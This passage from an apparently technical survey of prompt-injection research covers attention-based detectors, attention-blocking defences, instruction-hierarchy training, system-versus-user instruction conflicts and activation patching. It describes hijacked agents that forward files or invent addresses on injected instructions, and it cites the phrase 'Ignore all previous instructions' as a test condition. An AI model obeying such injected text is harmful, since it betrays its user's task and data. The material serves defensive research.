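| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Final-token injection probe | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention was the best signal for successful attacks on both models and a poor one for failed attacks. The final-token probe showed the reverse. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise a blatant injection and therefore reject it. One failed attack on Qwen demanded an "unrestricted expert mode" and the hidden system prompt. Qwen refused and offered to summarise the surrounding meeting notes. In a successful attack, an internal note in a support ticket asked for administrator addresses instead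 of a normal summary, and Qwen made some up. To obey such a note, the model has to use information from it, and attention measures that use more directly than a probe for suspicious text does.

The two groups of attacks also differ in wording, length and source, which could explain part of the gap. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some failed attacks by adding a line telling the model to treat the injected instruction as the controlling request and return only its result. These strengthened attacks make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a high attention score might partly reflect the added line. But they make up only 7% of the successes on Qwen, where the gap between successful and failed attacks is just as large.

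Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, more directly separated the presence of an injection from its control over the model. They computed the instruction's share of attention in every head and trained two probes on those shares, one to detect an injection and the other to predict whether the model would obey it. According to Gupta and Tembey's summary of the results, the first probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 across six models, but its score predicted obedience among attacked prompts with an AUROC of only 0.707. The probe trained on obedience reached 0.953, so attention patterns contain information about both whether an injection is present and whether the model will obey it.

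Even when the model obeys the attacker, the attention heads most prone to distraction (19 in Qwen and 12 in Gemma) still give the user's task some attention on average. On Qwen, the average attention score was 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for failed ones, which leaves the user's task with about 19% and 53% of the attention counted. On Gemma, the task's shares were about 23% and 48%. These results fit somewhat better with the model keeping the user's task alongside the attacker's than with abandoning it. However, the 19% is an average, so the model may have almost ignored the task in some runs and attended to it well in others.

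The judges also recorded the status of the user's task in each response. If attention to the task depends on whether the model has kept it, the share of attention on the task should be higher in successful attacks where the model still completed it than in those where it didn't. Comparing the existing scores for these two groups would be a more relevant test than any comparison with harmless prompts.

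### What happens in agents

Hung and colleagues reported that heads chosen on their synthetic sentences also work on other datasets. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this in October 2026 on the same five models, including in settings where the injection arrives in a tool result. They also tried a classifier of their own, which gives every head a weight that can be positive or negative. The table shows average AUROC over the models:

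| Test data | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on synthetic sentences | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on similar data | New classifier, trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tool results) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The detector transferred to single prompts as claimed, and mostly to emails, but it did little better than guessing on AgentDojo. Choosing new attention heads using AgentDojo data barely helped. The new classifier did well on AgentDojo only when trained on it, and scored between 0.62 and 0.65 when trained on other data.

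Length is probably part of the reason. AgentDojo's tool results are much longer than deepset's prompts, and the focus scores of clean and attacked runs largely overlap. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method for tracing an output back to the text that produced it, reports that the detector's best threshold changes with the length of the context, though Hung and colleagues found that length made little difference in their own tests.

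The direction of the shift also differed between datasets. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the 336 heads gave the instruction a larger share of attention on attacked AgentDojo runs than on clean ones. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, almost all the heads with meaningful weight in the classifier gave it a smaller share under attack. Attention Tracker's rule keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls, so it discards any signal the others could provide.

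These figures are rough because Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples, and about a quarter of Qwen2-1.5B's heads didn't keep a consistent direction when the researchers resampled the data. Their labels also record whether an injection was present, not whether the model obeyed it. If these small, older models ignored many of the attacks, we would expect weak detection, because attention was also a poor signal for failed attacks in Gupta and Tembey's tests. The results are a good reason not to rely on the focus score as an alarm in agents, but they are weaker evidence of what attention does during an actual hijacking.

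### Blocking attention to the injected text

All of this evidence is correlational. Heads might read the injected text because the model is already going to obey it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, tested for a causal role in Qwen3.5-27B, using 90 AgentDojo cases of which 28 were successful attacks. They first found that successful injections drew more attention than failed ones in layers 31 to 47 of the model's 64. Then they blocked that attention:

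1. Take a hijacked run up to the tool result that contains the injection.
2. In the chosen layers, add $-\infty$ to the attention score between the last token and every injected token, which makes those weights exactly zero.
3. Let the model write up to 512 tokens with the block in place.
4. Check whether it still makes the malicious tool call.

| Layers | Attention layers blocked | Malicious call disappeared |
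|---|---|---|
| 3 to 27 | 7 | 4 of 28 |
| 31 to 47 | 5 | 9 of 28 |
| 51 to 63 | 4 | 3 of 28 |

Blocking the middle range had the largest effect, even though the early range included more layers. But with 28 runs, the difference between nine and four is not conclusive. If the two results came from separate samples, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

In a gentler version of the experiment, Chen and colleagues added a constant $b$ to the same scores in layers 31 to 47, which multiplies the raw weight on the injected text by $e^b$. With $b = -1$, which cuts the raw weight to 37% of the original, one of the 28 malicious calls disappeared. Six disappeared with $b = -5$, and ten with $b = -10$. They also increased the weight in 32 runs where the attack had failed, and the model then made the malicious call in 5 of them with $b = +1$ and in 15 with $b = +10$.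 This steady trend makes it fairly likely that attention to the injected text in these layers helps cause the hijacking.

But 19 of the 28 hijackings still succeeded under the complete block. The last token could still attend to the injected text in the other attention layers, and other positions could attend to it in all of them and pass the information on. Qwen3.5-27B uses ordinary attention in only one layer out of four. The rest use linear attention, which needs less compute and doesn't assign a separate weight to each token, and the block doesn't affect those layers. Since blocking five layers often fails to remove the attacker's task, a low attention weight on the user's request in a few heads isn't enough to show that the user's task has gone.

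Chen and colleagues counted a run as changed when the malicious call disappeared, whatever the model did next. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether the model completed the user's task. Its defence multiplies each head's raw attention to untrusted text by a learned factor and leaves the rest of the model alone. For Llama-3.3-70B, that means training 46,080 numbers. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 23.1% to 0.9%, and utility under attack rose from 36.2% to 52.4%, close to the undefended model's 53.7% with no attack. Changing attention alone can therefore make the model complete more of its users' tasks. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, however, utility under attack fell from 30.9% to 18.4%.

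This defence prevents hijackings rather than interrupting them, because the factors apply from the moment the model starts to read the injected text. The model may therefore never reach the state in which it would have dropped the user's task. Applying the factors only once the model is about to make the attacker's tool call would be more informative.

Which heads change also matters. Most of the learned factors shift attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shift it towards that text. Shilov and colleagues also tried one fixed factor for every head in GPT-OSS-20B. When this cut the relative weight on untrusted text to about a quarter, 11.1% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with 1.1% for learned factors at similar utility. Cutting the weight to about a tenth reduced successful attacks to 1.5%, but utility fell from 60.8% to 50.8%. Some heads probably have to attend closely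 to the email for the model to summarise it, and that attention doesn't mean the model is obeying the email.

### From less attention to an abandoned task

Suppose the email assistant is about to forward contracts.pdf, and a few selected heads give the user's request 5% of their attention, down from 50% on a clean email. Concluding that the model has abandoned the summary would require three doubtful assumptions: that the other heads don't supply the request, that the request hasn't already reached the last token some other way, and that 5% of the attention means almost no influence.

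Attention Tracker selects heads whose attention to the instruction falls during an attack, so their average is almost guaranteed to fall in similar attacks. That average doesn't cover the heads left out. In Llama-3 8B, 83.5% of heads gave the instruction less attention on average in the attacked prompts used for selection, so the shift is widespread. But those prompts were also longer, because each had a sentence added to it, and any extra text takes some attention from the rest.

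An earlier layer may also have copied the request's content to the last token or to another position in the prompt. *AgentWatcher* (2026), another method for monitoring injections, cites several studies in which transformers gather the information from a stretch of text at a few tokens, such as full stops, and pass it on from there. A head could therefore pick up the request from a marker just after the user's message, and Attention Tracker would not count that as attention to the instruction. The version of Attention Tracker that Gupta and Tembey used leaves such markers out of the calculation.

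Finally, a weight measures how much of a token's value vector a head takes, but not how large that vector is or which way it points. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define a token's contribution to an attention output $o$ as

$$c_j = \alpha_j \, \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cos(o, \tilde v_j)$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the token's value vector after the head's final linear map. The contributions add up to one, and a token that pushes against the output gets a negative one. As an invented example, suppose the request has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of (5, 0), and the injection has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of (0, 1). The output is (1, 0.8). The request contributes 61% of it and the injection 39%, although the injection got four times the attention.

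Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four measures of token importance on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They removed the tokens that each measure ranked as important and checked how much the models' predictions suffered. Raw attention weights were the worst guide. *Important: You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of injections in student answers, reports a similar result for three warnings added to a grading prompt for Qwen3-4B. All three drew attention away from the injected text, but a warning that got more attention didn't necessarily suppress the attack better.

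This objection is weaker when we compare the same head with and without the injection. The injection can't change the request's value vectors, so if a head's weights on the request all fall to a tenth of what they were, the head adds a tenth as much of the request to the last token's vector. The distraction effect is therefore decent evidence that certain heads carry less of the user's request forward, but it doesn't show whether the model needed those heads to keep the task.

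Removing text and measuring the change in the output is a more direct test of influence than measuring attention, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out. *CausalArmor* (2026) reports that the request's influence on the agent's action collapses when an injection succeeds. Researchers could test whether this is also true inside the model by repeating the blocking experiment, but blocking attention to the user's request, instead of the injected text, from every position after the injection. If the assistant still forwarded the file and then wrote the summary, it must have been working from a copy of the request made earlier. If the summary disappeared, the assistant had been reading the request again after the attack, even if it gave the request little attention.

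## When instructions conflict, is the losing one still represented?

A hijacked model makes two mistakes. It treats a line of data as an instruction, and it lets that instruction override the user's. Researchers can study the second mistake separately by giving a model two explicit instructions that no reply can satisfy together, usually one in the system message and one from the user. The question is whether the model still represents the instruction it doesn't follow.

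### Training models to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed the ranking of instructions that most later work uses. They compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Under their ranking, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales bot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks. The model should ignore an instruction that doesn't fit, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed.

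"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, the training split requests like "write a 20 line poem in spanish" across levels of the hierarchy and taught the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. For conflicting instructions, it used "context ignorance", which teaches the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. The training made the model much more robust, even to kinds of attack left out of the training data, but also made it refuse more harmless requests that were written to look like attacks.

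Context ignorance trains only the model's output and doesn't require the model to delete the losing instruction from its state. In one example, the system message asks for a Spanish translation and the user's text is a command to output "execute_function()". The trained model translates the command, which it couldn't do without representing what the command says. A model can't tell that two instructions conflict without processing both, although it might drop one afterwards.

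OpenAI has since added a level for application developers, between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the current rule in terms of sets of acceptable replies. Let $F_0$ contain every possible reply and $G_k$ the replies that satisfy the $k$-th role, counting from the top. The replies still allowed after that role are

$$F_k = F_{k-1} \cap G_k, \quad \text{or } F_k = F_{k-1} \text{ when the two sets share no reply}$$

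If the system message requires at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five, no reply can satisfy both, so the system message overrides the user's request. If the user instead asks for Spanish, a reply can be ten sentences long and in Spanish, so the user's request still applies.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule with reinforcement learning, while a second model kept searching for lower-level messages that would break it. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer. The model became slightly worse at ordinary chat questions, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

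It also matters which conflicts a model is trained on. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals and constraints. In "summarise this paper in exactly three bullets", the summary is the goal and the three bullets are a constraint. They found that two existing training sets, one of them OpenAI's, contained no conflicts between goals, so they built 9,544 of their own. In one, the system message contains an instruction to wrap the user's message in tags, and the user tells the model to swap upper and lower case in the system message.

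These exercises look nothing like real use, but they transferred well. The researchers divided each model's score under conflict by its score without conflict, on four benchmarks that include rule-following and injected tool results. This ratio rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it.

### What open conflicts make easier to measure

When a hijacked email assistant forwards a file and never writes the summary the user asked for, the reason may have little to do with the attack. Tests with openly conflicting instructions avoid most of this ambiguity. A program can check whether the model followed an instruction such as "write at least ten sentences", and a separate run with only that instruction shows whether the model can follow it. Because the instructions exclude each other, the model also can't satisfy one and then the other, as hijacked agents often do.

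A limitation of this setup is that neither instruction is disguised as data. Both come from parties entitled to give instructions, so a model that obeys the wrong one has misjudged which takes priority, but it hasn't mistaken a supplier's email for a message from its user. The conflicts are also mostly between constraints, such as which greeting to use, and a reply with the wrong greeting can still answer the user's question. In the email example, the two goals compete. Evidence that a model keeps a losing constraint in its state therefore doesn't show that it would keep a losing goal.

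### Forty-one pairs of opposed constraints

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues ran the most detailed study of this kind in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (August 2026). They collected 41 pairs of opposed constraints, such as starting with "Hello" or with "Greetings", and wrote code to check which one each reply obeyed. Eight models answered ordinary questions under four conditions:

| Condition | System message | User message |
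|---|---|---|
| A | One constraint | The question |
| B | None | One constraint and the question |
| C | One constraint | The opposite constraint and the question |
| D | None | Both constraints and the question |

Condition C is the conflict. Its rate of system compliance is hard to interpret alone, because a model might follow the system's constraint for reasons unrelated to its being in the system message. Condition D supplies a baseline, and the System Authority Delta is the difference:

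$$\text{SAD} = R_C - R_D$$

$R_C$ is how often the model follows the constraint in the system message, and $R_D$ is how often it follows the same constraint when both conflicting constraints are in the user's message. For Gemma-4-31B, the delta $R_C - R_D$ is +0.45, so moving the constraint to the system message made a large difference. Since $R_C$ can't exceed 1, the model followed the constraint at most 55% of the time when both were in the user's message.

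Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. If it had followed the same constraints a hypothetical 40% of the time in condition D, the baseline, the delta would be −0.30, meaning that putting a constraint in the system message made the model less likely to follow it. If the baseline had also been 10%, the delta would be zero, meaning that the system message made no difference.

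The models fell into three groups. Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b followed the hierarchy. Some models, such as Gemma-3-27B with a delta of +0.02, showed almost no effect. Others, including two Llama models, had negative deltas, and Llama-3.1-8B's was the most negative. The wording around the constraints also mattered. Adding a claim of absolute priority to a plain system prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's. When the user's constraint began with "Ignore all previous instructions", the two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time.

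*Control Illusion*, an earlier test of six models, also found that separating system and user messages doesn't establish a reliable ranking between them, even for simple formatting rules.

Some replies point out that the system and user messages contradict each other, which shows that the model was still processing the losing constraint. Gemma-3-27B remarked on the contradiction in 34.3% of conflict replies and Gemma-4-E4B in 15.2%. The other six models each did so in at most 6.3%, but a reply that doesn't mention the conflict is poor evidence that the model has dropped the losing constraint. *Hidden Commitment*, a 2026 study of questions with two contradictory documents, found that a model can process the disagreement and still give a one-sided answer, even when the prompt asks it to disclose any conflict.

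### How much depends on where an instruction stands

A system message differs from a user message in rank, but it also usually comes first, has its own tags, and is often labelled a policy in its own text. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these factors by sending the same instruction in different places. They had AI agents running Claude Opus 5 write 1,080 scenarios, such as asking for the same data with field names in five different styles, and collected 1.89 million replies from 14 open models. Most of the models ran both with and without written reasoning, for 26 configurations in total.

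Order had a very large effect. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the model followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the same lines were in separate messages, the first won only 23 to 63% of the time. The families also differed in what they did with the operator's line, which stands for the developer's policy and came first in the system message (or the developer message, for gpt-oss):

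| Model family | Later line wins, among user, tool and memory lines | Operator's line wins against a later line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63% and 76% |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages above user messages, which probably explains some of the last row, though the gpt-oss models also use a different chat format. The Qwen models mostly follow the later instruction, even when the earlier one ranks higher. This helps an attacker, because an instruction planted in a tool result normally comes after the user's request and in a separate message.

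Laddha and colleagues also compared the operator's line in the real system message with the same words in a user message under the label "Operator policy for this deployment". In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the line did worse in the real system message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. The cause may be the line's position relative to the tool definitions, rather than the system role lowering an instruction's authority. The chat formats put those definitions beside the system message, so moving the line between messages also changed its position relative to them, and the drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no task tools.

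Writing the conflicting instructions in different languages can slightly change which one a model follows. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the languages differed, and the average increase across all 13 was 3 points.

These effects make the System Authority Delta harder to interpret, because conditions C and D differ in message boundaries as well as in roles. With no system message in either case, Qwen3-8B without reasoning followed the first of two lines 87% of the time when they shared a message and 34% when they were in separate ones, a difference of −0.53. So if the system's constraint comes first in condition D, a model that ignored roles could still get a strongly negative delta. Laddha and colleagues didn't test Llama, so it's unclear how much of Llama's result this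 explains.

Moving the losing instruction would often make it win. This should happen if the two instructions coexist, but it could also happen if one replaces the other and their order determines which.

### Reading the winner from the activations

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish conflicts the system won from those the user won. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, which is the average of its accuracy on each outcome. Because the user won about 90% of the conflicts, a classifier that always answered "user" would be right about 90% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

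A classifier without access to the activations still scored 0.80 using only which pair of constraints conflicted, which way round they were, and the style of wording on each side. Most of the probe's performance above chance was therefore predictable from the prompt's design, but the remaining 17 points had to come from something else in the activations. The gap was similar in Qwen2.5-7B (0.95 against 0.75) and gpt-oss-20b (0.93 against 0.77).

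The signal doesn't seem to be a general sign that the system instruction wins. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen2.5-7B on one category of constraint and tested it on another, it scored 0.50 on average, which is chance, compared with 0.68 within a category. The best Qwen result also came from the last token of the reply, after the model had already started with "Hello" or written in Spanish, so the probe may partly be detecting the content of the reply.

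Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, avoided that problem by reading Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Zeng expanded the *Control Illusion* dataset to 120,000 prompts, with conflicts over language, length and keywords. A probe trained on the activations predicted whether the reply would obey the higher-ranked instruction, the lower-ranked one, or neither. Its AUROC rose quickly through the early layers, levelled off around layer 10, and peaked above 0.89 in every setting.

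That score is less impressive than it looks. Zeng pooled the three outcomes into one AUROC because some were much more common than others, but pooling raises a probe's score if it simply assigns higher probabilities to the more common outcomes. Suppose the outcomes occur in 80%, 15% and 5% of prompts. A probe that ignored the activations and assigned those same probabilities to every prompt would have a pooled AUROC of 0.875. A comparison with such a probe would show how much the activations add.

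Even a perfect probe for which constraint wins would be consistent with both coexistence and replacement, as was the earlier probe for which of two tasks a model carries out. Steering along probe directions raised Llama's compliance with the system from 13.2% to 53.0%, so at least some of what these probes detect affects the outcome. Finding out whether the losing instruction still has any influence requires measuring its own contribution.

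### Two instructions and one word

Zeng also tried to measure this, by splitting the score of the first word of the reply into contributions from the two instructions. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the prompt and note the first token $y$ that the model is about to write.
2. For every attention head, take each instruction token's value vector after the head's final linear map, and multiply it by the weight the head gives that token from the last position. The result is what the head adds to the residual stream on that token's account.
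3. Measure how far this addition points along $w_y$, the vector that the model uses to score $y$. A positive number means that the token raises $y$'s score, and a negative number means that it lowers it.
4. Add the results over all heads and over all the tokens in one instruction.

For the system's instruction, with tokens $\mathcal{T}_A$, the total is

$$C_A = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_A} \sum_{\ell,h} \alpha_t^{\ell,h} \, \big(\tilde v_t^{\ell,h} \cdot w_y\big)$$

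where $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $\tilde v$ the mapped value vector. $C_B$ is the same sum for the user's instruction. Zeng then turned the totals into shares:

$$S_A = \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_B}, \qquad S_B = \frac{C_B}{C_A + C_B}$$

The shares add up to one, but either can be negative. If their signs differ, one instruction raises the score of the chosen word while the other lowers it. Zeng found opposite signs in 25.61% of system-user conflicts, compared with 16.42% when both instructions were in the user's message and one was presented as having majority support.

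This comes closer than any probe for the winning instruction to showing that both instructions still influence the model. Unlike a probe, the attribution follows a path the model uses to choose the word, from the instruction's tokens to the last position and then to the score. If the user's instruction had completely replaced the system's by that point, the system's tokens should contribute almost nothing to the score in either direction.

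The shares are a poor guide to which instruction is winning, however, as these invented totals show:

| Invented case | $C_A$ (system) | $C_B$ (user) | $S_A$ | $S_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both support the word | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Only the user's instruction supports it | −1 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the system's instruction supports it | 1 | −3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The last two rows have identical shares but opposite meanings, because dividing by a negative total flips both signs. Zeng reports that the system's instruction won in 10.92% of the opposed cases and concludes that the model detects these conflicts without resolving them in the system's favour. (The published caption calls this a share of all prompts, but that can't be right, because $S_A$ was at least as large as $S_B$ in only 6.52% of prompts.) The 10.92% figure counts cases with a positive $S_A$ and a negative $S_B$, which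 are ambiguous in the same way, because totals of 3 for the system and −1 for the user give the same shares as totals of −3 and 1. The count of opposed cases is unaffected, because the shares have opposite signs exactly when the totals do.

The figure of a quarter of conflicts is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two compatible instructions would push the word's score in opposite directions. If the signs were random, they would differ half the time. A sign doesn't measure size, so a system instruction that lowered the word's score by a negligible amount would count as opposition. The sum also leaves out indirect routes, such as a head that copies an instruction to another position, where a later head uses it. The vectors at the user's tokens may already contain some of the system's instruction, because it came earlier in the prompt.

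The other three quarters don't show replacement either. If a model is asked why Star Wars is popular, with one instruction to write ten sentences and another to write fewer than five, it might begin with "Star" either way. Both instructions could make that word more likely while having strong, opposing effects on when the reply ends.

Opposed contributions therefore support coexistence, but only for the first token and only in the prompts where they occur. The pair about greetings would allow a sharper test, because the first word settles the conflict. If the system prompt asks for "Hello", the user asks for "Greetings" and the model is about to obey the user, one could calculate how much the system's instruction contributes to the score of "Hello" minus the score of "Greetings". A clearly positive result, compared with runs in which a neutral sentence replaces the instruction, would mean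 that the losing instruction was still favouring "Hello" over "Greetings". The same subtraction should work for the email assistant, using the first token of a summary and the token that opens a call to the sending tool.

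## Can changing a model's activations restore the user's task?

Suppose the email assistant is about to forward contracts.pdf, and subtracting a vector from its activations just before it acts makes it write the summary the user asked for instead. If the vector contains no information about this particular request, the user's task must still have been accessible after the injection took effect.

The user's task needn't have been in the pre-action vector, though, because the model can reread the request after the edit. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, an edit at layer 24 leaves 12 layers for rereading, and the model runs all 36 again for each new token. A later edit leaves fewer layers for rereading, but an edit at the last layer can simply dictate how a summary begins, because that layer's vector sets the probabilities for the next word. A successful edit is therefore good evidence against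 a lasting loss of the user's task, but weak evidence against a loss that lasts for one token.

### What counts as success

Editing a model's activations can lower the attack success rate without restoring the user's task. An assistant asked to summarize an inbox might decline to help, write gibberish, or keep reopening the inbox until it runs out of steps. If it does write the summary, the edit may not be the reason, because many hijacked agents finish the user's task without one.

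Studies differ in which of these outcomes they measure in attacked runs:

| Study | What it changes | What it measures under attack | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The last prompt token's vector | Whether the model refuses the attack | The model refuses |
| Yu and colleagues | Vectors at chosen positions | Whether the attacker's goal succeeds | The attack stops |
| Dong and colleagues | The opening of the model's reasoning | Whether the attacker's goal succeeds | The attack stops |
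| *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* | One direction in the activations | Whether the model follows the original instruction | The model returns to the original task |
| *CounterSteer* | Vectors for all tool output | Both tasks, separately | The attack stops and the model completes more user tasks |

Yu et al. and Dong et al. also report how often models complete the user's task, but only in runs without an attack. Those figures show how much the edit harms ordinary work, but not whether the model completes the user's task when the edit stops an attack.

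### Patching a model into refusing

Wen and colleagues gave five models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the role of a customer service agent for an invented company called AcmeCorp. The system prompt told them to decline unrelated questions. The attacks came in the user's own message, so no separate user task was at stake. The patching went like this:

1. Sort the replies to attacks into compliant and resistant ones by looking for keywords.
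2. At each layer, average the last prompt token's vector over the resistant runs.
3. Rerun a prompt that the model had complied with, and overwrite the vector at one layer with that average.
4. Let the model continue, and count how often it now refuses. Wen and colleagues call this share the flip rate.

These are the flip rates for Qwen3-4B, along with those from a later experiment on indirect injections:

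| Layer | Direct attacks | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 8.7% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 16.0% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 28.7% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 28.0% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 40.0% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 43.3% |

The late jump for direct attacks appeared in all five models, not only Qwen3-4B. No model showed a meaningful effect before 44% of the way through its layers, and the effects peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through.

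The patched vector came from different prompts, so it might have carried over something about their wording. To check, Wen and colleagues used prompts that Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed and sometimes refused across several sampled replies. At layer 24, the average activation from runs that refused raised the chance of a refusal from 57% to 93%. The average from compliant runs left it at 54%. A random change of the same size lowered it to 15%, so disturbing the model at that layer isn't enough to make it refuse.

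Most of the effect fits into a small part of the vector. Wen and colleagues found the directions along which compliant and resistant states varied most, and applied only the part of the patch that lay along the first $k$ of them:

$$h' = h + U_k U_k^\top(\mu_{\text{res}} - h)$$

Here $h$ is the state in the compliant run, $\mu_{\text{res}}$ is the resistant average, and the columns of $U_k$ are the chosen directions. The vector has 2,560 dimensions, but changing just one flipped 33.3% of runs, and changing eight flipped 81.0%. In a slightly different version of the test, changing eight dimensions flipped 85.7% of runs, while a random eight-dimensional change of matched strength flipped 38.1%. For Qwen3-32B, it took 64 dimensions to flip more than 80% of runs, and the full patch flipped only 81.3%.

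Replacing only what the attention heads added at layer 24 flipped 21.4% of runs, and replacing only what the MLP added had the same effect. The rest of the signal must have arrived from earlier layers, so layer 24 probably isn't where the model selects which task to follow.

The peak stayed at layer 24 when the attacks came from public collections, but its height changed a lot. On one mixture of varied attacks, the patch flipped only 12.2% of runs, compared with 1.1% for random noise. The location is therefore fairly well established for this model, but the 90% figure depends on the attacks being similar.

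### The same patch on indirect injections

To test indirect injection, Wen and colleagues hid instructions in made-up knowledge-base passages. They wrote 600 prompts on 300 topics, and Qwen3-4B obeyed the injection in 150 of them. Patching in the average state from runs where the model resisted worked best at the last layer, where it flipped 43.3% of those 150 cases from obeying to resisting.

Random noise of the same size also flipped 43.3% at that layer, as did the average state from compliant runs, which shouldn't make a model refuse at all. The flip rate there seems to measure little more than how often a disturbance makes the model stop doing the attacker's task. Wen and colleagues think the problem was using an average. The pool had 300 topics, so the difference between the resistant average and any one compliant run was mostly a difference in topic.

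Wen and colleagues tried a cleaner source for the patch, states from the direct attacks, in a pilot with 60 prompts written as support tickets. The model had obeyed 44 of these, and the patch flipped 95.5% of those 44 runs at layer 24. A patch made from the pilot's own resistant average, which came from only 16 runs, flipped 15.9%. A suitable patch to the late layers can evidently make a model refuse an indirect injection. But the pilot was small and used a single kind of framing, and they compared the result with the weaker average, not with random noise.

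We also can't tell from the pilot whether the model still had information about the user's task. The patch came from runs in which the model had refused an inappropriate request, and the patched model produced fluent refusals, which it could do without any information about what the user wanted.

On agent runs, the patch had no more effect than random noise at any layer. Wen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on 36 hijacked runs from one benchmark and 10 from AgentDojo, patching either the last prompt token or the token where the attacker's action began. At layer 16 on the first benchmark, patching where the action began flipped 28% of runs, and random noise flipped 31%. The effect also shrank when Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, peaking at 21%. Perhaps the model shifts to the attacker's task gradually, over many tokens, so no single vector controls the outcome.

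### Swapping states between agent runs

Yu and colleagues did find large effects in AgentDojo by editing activations at a single position. They used Qwen-2.5-7B and more closely matched pairs of runs, which may explain the difference. Both runs in a pair had the same user task and tool output layout, but the model obeyed the injection in one and resisted it in the other.

They then swapped the pre-action vectors within each pair. At layer 20, putting the hijacked run's vector into the resisted run made the attack succeed in 65.4% of cases. With the opposite swap, the attack succeeded in only 15.2% of the hijacked runs. When they instead used a random direction, a random vector from the same layer, or a patch at a different position, the attack succeeded in 5.6 to 7.5% of the resisted runs.

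The 15.2% may not reflect a recovery of the user's task, because the patch itself may have supplied that task. Yu and colleagues label a run "resisted" only if the model ignored the injection and completed the user's task, and both runs in a pair have the same user task. The replacement vector therefore comes from a run in which the model went on to complete the very task that the patch is meant to restore.

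The edit in the other direction is more informative about rereading. When Qwen-2.5-7B received a hijacked vector at layer 20, it followed the attacker's task in about two thirds of cases, even though the user's request was still in the context and the model had several of its 28 layers left in which to reread it. The chance to reread doesn't automatically restore the user's task, so rereading is a somewhat weaker explanation for the cases where an edit does restore it.

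### Editing without a second run

A swap needs another run to copy from. Yu and colleagues also tested an edit that uses only a fixed direction $d$, the normalised difference between the average hijacked state and the average resisted state in separate training runs:

$$h' = h - \lambda \max(0,\ h \cdot d - \mu_{\text{clean}})\, d$$

The term $h \cdot d$ measures how far the state lies along the hijacked direction, and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ is the average of $h \cdot d$ in runs without an attack. If $h \cdot d$ is no greater than $\mu_{\text{clean}}$, the edit doesn't change the state.

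The edit's effect depends heavily on the strength $\lambda$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean average is 1 and the hijacked state scores 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the edit brings the score back to 1. With $\lambda = 32$, the value used in the larger AgentDojo tests, the score drops to −61. An edit that large cancels the attack's contribution and also pushes the state far towards the side where models resist injections and finish their tasks.

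In a test on 96 runs, editing the right position mattered a great deal. These are the attack success rates:

| Position of the edit | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Pre-action token | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Random token in the context | 83.3% | 82.3% |

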